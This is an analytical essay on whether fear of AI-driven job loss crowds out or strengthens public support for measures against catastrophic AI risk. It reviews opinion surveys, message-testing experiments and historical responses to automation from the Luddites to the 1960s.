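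The most popular of the four policies is also the one most likely to reduce catastrophic risk. But the statement was about regulation to "minimise unintended harm", and people could have been thinking of lost jobs, biased decisions or a rogue AI. Someone who chose it might support strict rules on hiring software and have no opinion about testing models for their ability to design viruses.

The researchers disagree about what the results mean. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), Elena Simperl, who directs its AI institute, says the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to do it better. Her colleague Bobby Duffy thinks people's instinct is to "move more carefully". The results fit Duffy's reading slightly better, since most people accepted slower development or adoption in exchange for protection. But the researchers didn't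 ask whether people wanted AI to slow down for its own sake.

The published results also don't show how many people want both close regulation and the tax on firms that replace workers. Since 66% support close regulation and 53% support the tax, between 19% and 53% must support both. That means anywhere from about a third of the tax's supporters to all of them could also want close regulation.

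## Does worry about jobs raise or lower support for measures against catastrophe?

Worry about jobs probably does not make people less worried about catastrophe, but there is little evidence that it leads them to support measures to prevent one. Apparently nobody has published an experiment that gets people thinking about job loss and then asks whether they support measures such as limits on training the most powerful models. The closest experiments either tested the opposite effect or asked about AI regulation in general.

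### Is there only so much worry to go round?

The case for crowding out draws on the *finite pool of worry*, the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when one danger worries them more, others worry them less. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, describes an experiment in which Argentine farmers rated their worry about politics, the weather and prices from 0 to 10. When they received a forecast of bad growing weather, they worried more about the weather and less about politics, although nothing political had changed.

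Weber also describes a "single action bias", in which people who take one step against a danger often stop there, perhaps because that step makes them feel safer. Radiologists often stop searching an X-ray once they have found one abnormality. A voter who has backed a retraining scheme might similarly feel that somebody has dealt with AI.

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a much larger test of the finite pool of worry. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Ratings of how serious climate change was did not change significantly on three of four measures. The fourth, its seriousness for respondents and their families, fell by only 0.10 points on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's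 future than COVID-19, while 33% thought the opposite.

Attention to climate change did fall. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of the British tweets that Evensen and colleagues collected from the year before March 2020, but in only 0.064% of those from the next six months. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) also found that as people in the United States, Italy and China became more worried about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. This is evidence against the hypothesis, and one of the researchers was Weber, the psychologist who did most to apply it to climate change.

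The hypothesis may still hold in some cases. Climate protests and the Australian wildfires happened between the two British surveys and could have offset an effect of the pandemic. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence mixed and cites work in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. But some of the apparent support is weak. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* counts a drop in tweets about climate change as evidence for the hypothesis, although people can tweet less without worrying less.

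If attention is scarcer than worry, job loss could push catastrophe out of the news without making anyone less afraid of it. But the amount of attention AI gets isn't fixed either. Suppose newspapers publish 100 stories about AI a week, 20 of them about catastrophe. If fear about jobs raised the total to 200 and catastrophe's share fell from 20% to 12%, readers would see 24 stories about catastrophe, four more than before.

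Attention may also spread between dangers that people connect. An earlier analysis of the pandemic, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), found that when COVID-19 got more attention, climate change and terrorism got less but unemployment got more. The pandemic was putting people out of work, so its link to unemployment was much more obvious than the link between AI that does accounting work and AI that escapes human control.

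### How could fear for jobs carry over?

Sisco and colleagues also found that people whose worry about COVID-19 grew tended to become more worried about climate change, and concluded that "worry begets worry". Worry should spread more easily between two harms from the same technology. A woman whose employer replaces her with an AI system learns that AI is more capable than she thought. She may also decide that the companies selling it don't care what happens to people like her, and stop believing them when they say their models are safe. Either conclusion would give her a reason to want outside controls on AI.

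The best experiments on whether worries about AI compete tested the reverse effect, whether warnings of extinction distract the public from harms that AI is already causing, as critics had charged. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three studies with 10,800 participants from an online survey platform. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

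Each study had four groups. Three each read five headlines, with the opening lines of each story, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

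The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look statistically significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. An asterisk marks the results that stayed significant after this adjustment.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
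|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |
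| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. It did not consistently make immediate harms seem less serious. The only sign that it distracted people from those harms was the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and did not recur in the larger Study 3. In Study 1, the existential headlines also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm.

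In all four groups of Study 3, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones but about equal in impact. These ratings did not measure fear, and the immediate harms included bias and misinformation as well as job loss, so the caption "we fear for our jobs more than we fear for our survival" in University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* overstates the findings. The difference in likelihood is also unsurprising, because the immediate harms are already happening.

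### Why the result can't simply be turned around

Someone who reads that AI might kill everyone can easily infer that it might also take her job, but reading that AI can do her job gives her much less reason to infer that it might kill everyone. So stories about job loss could distract people from extinction, or leave their views of it unchanged, even if stories about extinction never distract them from job loss.

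Hoes and Gilardi may have collected some initial evidence on this question. Participants who read headlines about immediate risks also rated existential risks, and the first two studies asked about a petition for responsible AI development or about AI policies. The article estimates only the effects of the headlines about existential risks, but the data are public, so other researchers could estimate the effects of the headlines about immediate risks.

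The immediate risks in the headlines were mostly harms such as discrimination and misinformation. A proper test would use stories about job loss alone and ask about particular measures, such as requiring developers to test whether a model can help design a virus. It should also make some participants divide a fixed budget between those tests and help for displaced workers, so that they could not fully support both.

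### Are people who worry about AI keener to regulate it?

People who see more risk in AI are more supportive of restricting it, in every large survey that has compared the two. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults that asked about unusually strong measures, including a ban on developing AI smarter than humans and a global ban on data centres large enough to train it. People who saw one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) more risk in AI were 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing its development and 0.59 more supportive of bans. These effects are large for an opinion survey, and they remained after the researchers accounted for trust, age, income, education and politics.

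The measure of risk was the average of answers to four questions about human extinction and harm to the respondent, to other Americans and to future generations. None of the questions mentioned jobs. People who rated one of these risks high usually rated the others high too, so the average cannot show which fear led to support for a ban.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Those who thought AI was a high risk were more likely to agree that it needed regulation, but occupation made no significant difference. Lundgren and Tallberg take this to mean that fears about displacement are widely shared rather than concentrated in certain jobs. Alternatively, fear for one's job may have little to do with support for regulation. Broad occupational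 groups are also a poor guide to who feels threatened.

The researchers also showed people pairs of invented regulatory proposals and asked which they preferred. Proposals that put safety before innovation were chosen more often, by 12 percentage points. This preference was strongest among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally. It was about equally strong for proposals on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

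People's views on who should make the rules depended more on the setting. They preferred government control to self-regulation by technology companies for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between the two for the workplace. They also favoured international rules much more clearly for warfare than for the workplace. This could be a problem for anyone hoping to use worry about jobs to build support for measures against catastrophe, because the strongest of those measures would need governments to cooperate. If people come to think of AI as a workplace issue, they may be satisfied with weaker or more local rules.

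One way fear for jobs could raise support for measures against catastrophe is through distrust of AI companies. The two surveys' results also differ on whether such distrust is linked to support. Bullock and colleagues found that Americans who trusted the companies less were more supportive of slowing AI down, though not of bans once the researchers accounted for perceived risk. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation.

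### Why correlation cannot show carry-over

People who are uneasy about new technology in general will tend both to worry about jobs and to support bans, even if neither opinion affects the other.

Suppose that 50 of 100 people are uneasy about AI and 50 are relaxed. Of the uneasy people, 80% worry about jobs and 80% support a ban on the most dangerous systems. Of the relaxed people, 20% worry about jobs and 20% support the ban. Suppose also that within each group, those who worry about jobs are no more likely than the others to support the ban.

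Fifty people worry about jobs, 40 of them uneasy and 10 relaxed. Thirty-four of the 50, or 68%, support the ban (32 uneasy and 2 relaxed). Among the 50 who don't worry about jobs, only 16, or 32%, support it. A pollster would find that people who worry about jobs are more than twice as likely to support the ban. But if a campaign made all 100 people worry about jobs, support would stay at 50%.

General unease could even hide crowding out. If worrying about jobs lowered support for the ban by 10 percentage points, the pollster would still find 58% support among the worried and 32% among everyone else. Adjusting for age or education would not fix this, because people of the same age and education can differ in how uneasy they are.

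### What do people want when they hear that machines may take their jobs?

Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who hears the warning. In several of them, the warning changed people's beliefs but hardly changed which policies they wanted. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three such experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019). The paper reports that making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

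In a later experiment, Zhang and Anil Menon told some of their 2,440 American participants to expect job losses from "transformative AI" by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but did not meaningfully change support for government responses such as retraining.

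People can react in opposite ways even when the average effect is small. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about automation, which made them less worried overall. The information shifted participants' policy demands in opposite directions, depending on their prior beliefs about the future of work.

Other researchers found that fear of automation does change what people want, but they disagree about how. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh found that this fear makes workers want higher taxes and more redistribution. Workers also planned to join a union instead of learning new skills or changing occupation, according to a summary in Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023). Higher taxes and redistribution, like most remedies for job loss, would do little to make AI less dangerous.

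In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) found almost the reverse. Most people liked new technology at work and few wanted to slow its adoption, but those who were concerned about technology did want to slow it and showed little sign of wanting more compensation. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports a more recent survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, in which people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job loss to policies that help workers adapt.

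An experiment by Anelli and colleagues supports the same conclusion. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes how workers watched videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos raised support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for redistribution.

These results are the most encouraging sign that worry about jobs could raise support for measures against catastrophe, because slowing AI down is one of the few measures that could reduce both job loss and catastrophic risk. But many of these people may have wanted only slower adoption by employers, which would not stop developers from building more dangerous models.

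Differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement. Watching a machine do your own work is more vivid than reading a forecast about the economy. The policies listed in a survey matter too, since respondents can't choose limits on technology if the only options are retraining and benefits.

Battiston and colleagues tested more general stories on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Of those who read no story, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. A pessimistic story about what these technologies would do to jobs raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, but it did not lead people to any particular remedy. Support for stronger regulation or breaking up big technology companies rose slightly, and about as much among people who read an optimistic story.

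### Can people want more welfare and fewer limits on AI?

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, found that they can. In July 2023, the researchers gave 1,041 British adults three work tasks: improving an email, judging two arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged about half the participants to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

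The ChatGPT group were no more afraid of losing their jobs than the others were. They were less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity or to support government limits on it, but they favoured progressive social policy more and placed themselves further to the left.

Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these participants expected AI to help them personally but worried about what it would do to other people. If so, concern for society can lead people to want a stronger welfare state without making them want safer AI. Americans are much more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs nationally than to fear for their own, so their concern about jobs may not increase their support for AI safety either.

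The experiment is limited because all the participants already had ChatGPT accounts and the 2023 version could do only small parts of most jobs. Someone who watched a current AI agent finish a day's work might react with more fear. Using the tool, rather than a warning about jobs, changed people's minds, so the results do not show that worry about other people's jobs makes anyone less concerned about extinction.

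### Do people blame trade and immigration instead?

Fear for jobs can raise support for limits on AI only if people blame AI for the threat. *Misattributed Blame*, a study using data from 2016, argues that American workers often blame globalisation instead. Workers whose jobs were at greater risk of automation were more opposed to trade and immigration. This is also a correlation, and some of those workers may have lived in towns where imports really had closed factories.

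Telling people about automation does not seem to shift blame for job losses away from trade and immigration. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that participants in Zhang's three experiments kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs. One explanation is that they held those views for reasons unrelated to work.

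Politicians may also win votes more easily by blaming foreigners than by blaming technology. According to Battiston and colleagues, Borwein and others found that offshoring increases support for candidates who promise to protect workers in a way that automation and AI do not.

A graduate who can't find work and doesn't know why could blame foreign applicants as easily as AI. She might then support tighter immigration rules, which would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Blaming foreign applicants rather than AI is probably less common now than in 2016, because AI is constantly in the news and employers often name it when they announce job cuts.

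### Do worries about AI compete in politics?

Mowshowitz argues in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that explaining one way in which AI is frightening does not usually make another seem less frightening. He also thinks most things that help with present harms are neutral or helpful for existential risk. He calls Hoes and Gilardi's result "rather definitive". But as a commenter on his post objects, their experiments do not show that concern about present harms leaves concern about extinction intact. The commenter adds that people who think a present harm is the real problem may look for a narrow solution to it, and draw money and talent away from preventing catastrophe.

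Mowshowitz allows for some exceptions. Attention can be limited, especially in politics, and some quick fixes for present harms would not work on more capable systems. Critics who hear several arguments may also attack the weakest and ignore the rest. A campaigner who warned about both jobs and extinction could therefore lose a listener who found either warning silly.

The effect on organised politics is harder to judge than the effect on individual opinion. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once accepted the distraction argument, now thinks it was wrong about both. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's post, he says that campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they are generally unwilling to work together. Mowshowitz disagrees about the order, and thinks concerns about AI ethics have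 made the word "safety" so unpopular with the later administration and many in Congress that it is now harder to warn them about existential risk. Both offer only impressions, and their dispute is about AI ethics in general, not jobs.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's findings leave open how institutions divide their funding and regulatory attention. Suppose a legislature has time for one AI bill this year. If it chooses retraining over testing dangerous models, action on jobs will have displaced action against catastrophe, even though no voter has become less worried about extinction. But if it would otherwise have passed no AI bill, the retraining law hasn't displaced any measure against catastrophe, unless legislators then decide that they have dealt with AI.

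## Do messages about jobs move people to act?

Messages about jobs seem to move people more than messages about extinction do, but there is little evidence that they lead many people to act. In an American study, people found messages about jobs the most compelling and messages about extinction the least. In a British trial, arguments about AI's environmental harm increased people's willingness to act much more than arguments about job loss did, and arguments about extinction had the least effect.

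Polls about worry cannot show whether messages about jobs move people to act, because people can say they are very concerned about AI and jobs yet never sign a petition or write to a politician.

### Ranking eighteen messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested their advice to talk about jobs and children on 1,063 Americans. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

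This method is called *MaxDiff*, short for maximum difference scaling. The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

A message scores +1 if everyone picks it as most compelling and −1 if everyone picks it as least compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues do not give their own formula, but a score of zero in their results also means that people picked a message as most and least compelling about equally often.

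In this invented example, 100 people each see the same four messages once.

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +0.20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −0.35 |

Making people choose stops them from calling every message compelling. But the scores always add up to zero, so they show only how the messages compare with one another. They would be the same whether all 100 people were about to join a protest or none of them would ever act. The ten people who picked extinction might even be the only ones who would act on any message.

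People may also misjudge what would move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a Facebook advertising experiment in which forceful appeals worked better than polite requests, although focus groups had said they preferred polite ones.

In the American results, messages about jobs scored highest and those about existential risk lowest. Messages about children also scored well, with the least variation. Existential risk ranked last or second to last for most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

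With only three messages per theme, a single message can change a theme's average. One about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real did so badly that it lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been zero. Different messages about extinction might also have done better, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of those about inequality and mental health. Messages about extinction did poorly, but the results do not show that Americans ignore catastrophic risk in general, because an attack with weapons of mass destruction would also be a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that news about global security raised the score for weapons, but people may also find an attack easier to picture than a machine takeover.

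Another study supports this second explanation. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* found that the most compelling story it tested was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. One story cannot settle the matter, but it suggests that a distant danger can hold people's attention if it happens to a particular person.

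### Why people who fear for their jobs may not turn to politics

Trippenbach and colleagues also drew on focus groups, whose findings make the high score for jobs less encouraging. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. They often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility.

People may therefore find a message about jobs compelling because it is about their own lives, and respond by signing up for a course. This fits Makridis's finding that workers who thought their jobs were at risk were more likely to look for new ones. A campaigner would have to persuade people both that AI threatens their jobs and that the government should do something about it.

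Google searches record what people do rather than what they say they would do. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through open letters from experts and an international summit on AI safety. They rose in August 2025, after news coverage of the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian who had been talking to a chatbot. Search data are volatile, and people who look up a topic may never campaign on it. But if the rise reflects a real interest in regulation, harm to a child prompted that interest rather than job loss.

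### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British non-profit that studies protest movements, has run the only large trial of which AI harms make people willing to act. It registered its plans in advance and randomly assigned arguments to 3,467 British adults. The 11 arguments covered subjects including surveillance, biased algorithms and extinction. *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (Rogers, Levin and Eubanks, 2026), whose first author is the lab's director of research, reports that environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, job loss ranked much lower and extinction came last.

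*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder, gives some of the scores on the lab's index. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

The founder does not explain how the lab calculated the index. Because the top score is exactly 100, the lab probably gave 100 to the strongest argument and measured the others against it. If so, a score of 58 does not mean that 58% of people would act over job loss.

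The real differences could be large or small, depending on which rating the index counts as zero. Suppose participants rated their willingness to act from 1 to 7, and those who read about the environment averaged 4.0. If zero on the index meant a rating of 1, the averages would be 2.74 for job loss and 1.42 for extinction. If zero meant 3.5, perhaps because people who read nothing gave that rating, the averages would be 3.79 and 3.57. The index would be the same in both cases, but in the second all three arguments would have had nearly the same effect.

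More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, according to the founder. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, even if it took only a few seconds. But the overall figure does not show which arguments led people to sign, or how many would have signed without reading any.

The difference in signatures between two arguments would also have to be large to show that one worked better. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal written before the trial, describes the lab's plan to divide participants into groups that read about different harms. If the final trial followed this plan and each participant read one argument, about 315 people read each argument. Chance could then easily produce a gap of five or six percentage points between two groups. The lab also warned in the proposal that messages that work in an experiment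 might not work in a real campaign.

Rogers and colleagues have some interest in the result. Eubanks runs the Climate Emergency Fund, which has funded the lab and has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. In their article, they urge other funders to do the same. Registering the trial in advance limits how much these interests could have affected the analysis, but not which findings they chose to emphasise.

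The Contentious Politics of AI Network's early 2026 newsletter, *Monthly contestation updates*, instead reports that the lab found AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern and was therefore the harm most likely to prompt protest. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* also mentions the lab's research when discussing whether autonomous weapons could help build a broader movement.

Both accounts can be right if the lab measured concern separately from willingness to act. Rogers and colleagues report that job loss is the harm people mention most without prompting. So people may mention job loss most often, rate warfare as most concerning, and be most willing to act on the environment. In that case, the newsletter was wrong to infer from people's concern that they would protest.

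### Anger, nearness and concern for others

According to the founder, anger was the only emotion in the trial that predicted action. Rogers and colleagues describe anger more cautiously, as the emotion "most strongly associated" with action. People were also more willing to act when they thought a harm was happening now, and when they were concerned for others, especially people they felt responsible for.

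These findings are weaker than the ranking of harms, because the lab randomised the arguments but not the emotions. Someone who already distrusts technology companies may be both angrier and more willing to sign, so making other people angry might not make them sign. The lab also expected anger to matter. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), it had already called anger the most obvious ingredient of a movement.

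If anger does move people to act, messages about job loss are at a disadvantage, because people who miss out on a job due to AI rarely know whom to be angry with.

The finding about concern for others may be more useful to campaigners, because more Americans expect job losses nationally than fear for their own jobs. A mother worried about her son's first job, for example, might take more action than a worker worried about her own job.

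### Why did jobs come first in only one study?

The simplest explanation for the different results is that only the British trial compared jobs with the environment, because Trippenbach and colleagues did not test a message about the environment. Jobs ranked ahead of extinction in both studies.

The methods also measured different things. American participants had to pick the most compelling message even if they thought none would make them act, whereas British participants read an argument and could then say they were unwilling to do anything. A message that is interesting but gives people no idea what to do could score well on the American test and badly on the British one.

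National differences probably matter too. Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and rising living costs made messages about jobs more powerful in the United States. But the British are not relaxed about work either. King's College London found that half of the British public expected AI's economic impact to be worse than a normal recession. Nobody has run a trial like the British one in the United States, so it is hard to tell how much the country matters.

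The news can also change the results. When Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was in the headlines for making fake nude images of people, the lab saw a surge of anger about child safety in participants' written answers.

Environmental concerns also give people somebody to put pressure on. Rogers and colleagues note that every data centre needs a planning application, a water permit and elected officials willing to approve it. Seattle's council received more than 96,000 emails from residents before it adopted a moratorium. A law firm, by contrast, can stop recruiting juniors without a council hearing.

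The founder contrasts local campaigns like these with a protest in London in February 2026, the largest yet by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction. About 300 people came. In the same period, a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, since marching takes much more effort than signing a petition. But the turnout may also overstate the appeal of extinction as a cause, because Transformer describes the march as a coalition with support from a group that organises against data centres.

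### Should campaigners start with near harms?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with harms that people already recognise, then direct the resulting pressure towards rules that also cover catastrophic risk. In their main example, public anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead governments to require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The same rules could later catch a model that helps people make weapons. They compare this with how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy, but accept that AI may not follow the same path.

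One objection is that public pressure might lead to the wrong measures. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that governments could stop at symbolic bans or age limits for chatbots, which would calm people without making AI much safer. Companies could also dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

The theme of job loss scored highest in the American study, but it is harder to connect with safety rules than the theme about children. Testing chatbots before release is an obvious response when one encourages a teenager to harm himself, but it would do little to protect anyone's job.

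Environmental campaigns can miss the larger danger too. In Uruguay, campaigners discovered that a planned Google data centre would use two million gallons of drinking water a day. Google eventually built a smaller one that did not use water for cooling. According to Rogers and colleagues, the project went ahead only because of these changes. The changes helped people short of water, but did little to stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

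Another objection is that the strategy looks manipulative. One commenter on the founder's post thinks the arguments for extinction risk are wrong and would not join a movement devoted only to it, but would join one about harms that are already visible. This supports the founder's case for a broader campaign. But if he joined and later learned that the organisers cared about jobs only as a way to recruit people, which AI companies would have a strong incentive to tell him, he might reasonably feel used.

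The objection does not apply to everyone who emphasises near harms. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the research institute AI Now, explains in its *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* that she is worried about how AI companies are already reshaping society. A group that fears extinction could also avoid the objection by being open about both concerns. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that mentioning extinction would not make people care less about near harms, though it might put off some listeners, such as the founder's commenter.

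Anger can turn into resignation if people think nothing will change, so a campaign that presents mass unemployment as certain gives its supporters little reason to act. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people could design AI to serve the public.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion and policy, so it is also a counterexample to the claim that extinction cannot move the public. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not abstract to the film's audience, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima and in many cases remembered the Second World War. This is plausible, but it means that people can respond to an enormous danger once they have something to picture. Trippenbach and colleagues also concede that they have no direct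 experimental evidence that the psychological barriers they describe, such as avoiding thoughts of death, apply to AI.

Campaigners may not always need the public's support to persuade legislators. ControlAI, a group that warns about extinction, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures, with three full-time staff. Unlike a member of the public who may see only a headline, a legislator can spend an hour questioning an expert. Groups that switched entirely to messages about jobs could lose this kind of support. The founder wants ControlAI to keep making its case to legislators while other groups use near-term harms to win over the public.

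But politicians risk little by publicly supporting AI laws before they have to vote on them, and Britain's planned AI bill has stalled. The founder thinks an organised public could stop companies from delaying or weakening such laws. People who got involved to protect jobs or rivers would then have to keep up the pressure for a bill about testing the most powerful models, and neither study tested whether they would.

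## Did earlier automation scares leave lasting rules on technology?

Earlier automation scares left very few lasting rules on technology. Governments mostly responded with training and public works, and the fear faded once jobs were plentiful again. Most of the rules that lasted came from workers who could already delay new machines, and some concerned control and surveillance more than unemployment.

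A lasting rule, as counted here, governs how people build or use a technology and outlives the scare that prompted it. Measures that only compensate workers, such as retraining programmes, do not count, however long they last. The alarm over spray cans did leave a lasting rule, because the 1977 law that gave the EPA power over ozone-destroying substances was still forcing decisions ten years later.

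### The Luddites and the frame-breaking laws

The stocking-makers who started breaking machines around Nottingham in 1811 objected to employers who pushed down wages by hiring untrained workers and by using wide frames to knit cloth that they cut up and sewed into cheap stockings. The stocking-makers worked on knitting frames themselves and did not object to machines in general. Machine-breaking then spread to the north-west and Yorkshire.

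In March 1812 Parliament made breaking a frame punishable by death. It repealed that act in December 1813, but a 1788 law protecting frames from destruction by workers stayed in force until 1889.

Gravener Henson, a leader of the stocking-makers, asked Parliament to ban the cheap methods. The House of Commons passed a weakened bill in 1812, but the Lords rejected it. Wool finishers in Yorkshire had once been protected by a statute from the 1550s that banned gig mills, which raised the nap on cloth by machine. The ban lasted more than 250 years, until Parliament repealed it in 1809, when manufacturers wanted to use the machines. It therefore no longer protected the workers who broke machines three years later.

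### Limits on machine hours in the 1930s

Americans began to talk about "technological unemployment" in the 1920s because many people were out of work even though factories were fairly busy, according to *Mechanization in Industry*. Kevin Baker's *The Future of Work, a History* (Portside) quotes a 1928 *New York Times* headline that blamed machines for idle hands, when only 4.2% of workers were unemployed. The Great Depression made the fear much stronger, and many people thought machines had caused the Depression by producing more than anyone could buy.

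Union leaders were not asking for limits on machines. The New Republic (1927) observed that organised labour had officially stopped opposing them and wanted higher wages as productivity grew. At a congressional hearing published as *Unemployment in the United States*, Representative Emanuel Celler asked whether employers could delay labour-saving devices until the workers they displaced could find other jobs. William Green, the president of the American Federation of Labor, replied that labour had not asked for that. Yet he told the committee that 100 machines were replacing 25,000 men in the shoe industry.

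Employers drew up the limits on machinery. In 1933 Congress let each industry write a "code of fair competition", which became law once President Roosevelt approved it. The cotton code, which the International Labour Office published along with other early codes, barred mills from running their spindles or looms for more than two 40-hour shifts a week. It also let a committee of manufacturers recommend that mills obtain a certificate before installing extra machinery. The wool code had the same limit on hours. The index to the Senate Finance Committee's *Investigation of the National Recovery Administration* lists a limit on new machinery in the alloy casting code.

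The cotton code's stated aims included reducing unemployment and relieving "overcapacity". Its limit of 80 hours a week cut output by a third at any mill that had been running its looms for 120 hours. This appealed to manufacturers because, with less cloth on the market, every mill could charge more.

The certificate rule would not have stopped machines from replacing people either, because it exempted mills that replaced old looms with the same number of new ones. An owner could have swapped 100 looms for 100 faster ones that needed half as many weavers. A separate rule did protect workers by stopping mills from increasing anyone's workload without approval.

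In May 1935 the Supreme Court ruled the system of codes unconstitutional, so the limits on machines lasted less than two years. The idea of a shorter working week survived. In 1938 Congress passed a law that led to a standard 40-hour week with extra pay for overtime, but employers could still run their machines all night.

### Training and commissions, 1955 to 1966

Fear of automation returned in the 1950s, when machines began to run whole production lines and computers entered offices. According to Portside, automatic tools at a Ford engine plant in Ohio cut the workforce needed by 90%. Some car workers wanted a 30-hour week for 40 hours' pay. Their union's leader, Walter Reuther, thought it would be "silly" to try to stop technological progress, and used the union's strength to find laid-off members other jobs at Ford.

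In 1962 Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act, which paid for displaced workers to retrain. A broader training law replaced it in 1973. Federal training continued after the scare, but it did not limit the use of machines.

In March 1964 a group of academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". They predicted that computers and automatic machines would leave much of the country without work, and asked for public works and a guaranteed income. The three revolutions were in automation, human rights and weapons, meaning the nuclear arms race. The group therefore raised job loss and a threat to human survival together, as some campaigners on AI hope to do now.

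Johnson responded only partly to the section about jobs. According to Portside, he largely kept to his existing plans, spending more on education, training and public works but not introducing a guaranteed income. There is little sign that worry about automation helped to control nuclear weapons. Governments had already signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests the year before, and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons grew out of fears that more countries would get the bomb.

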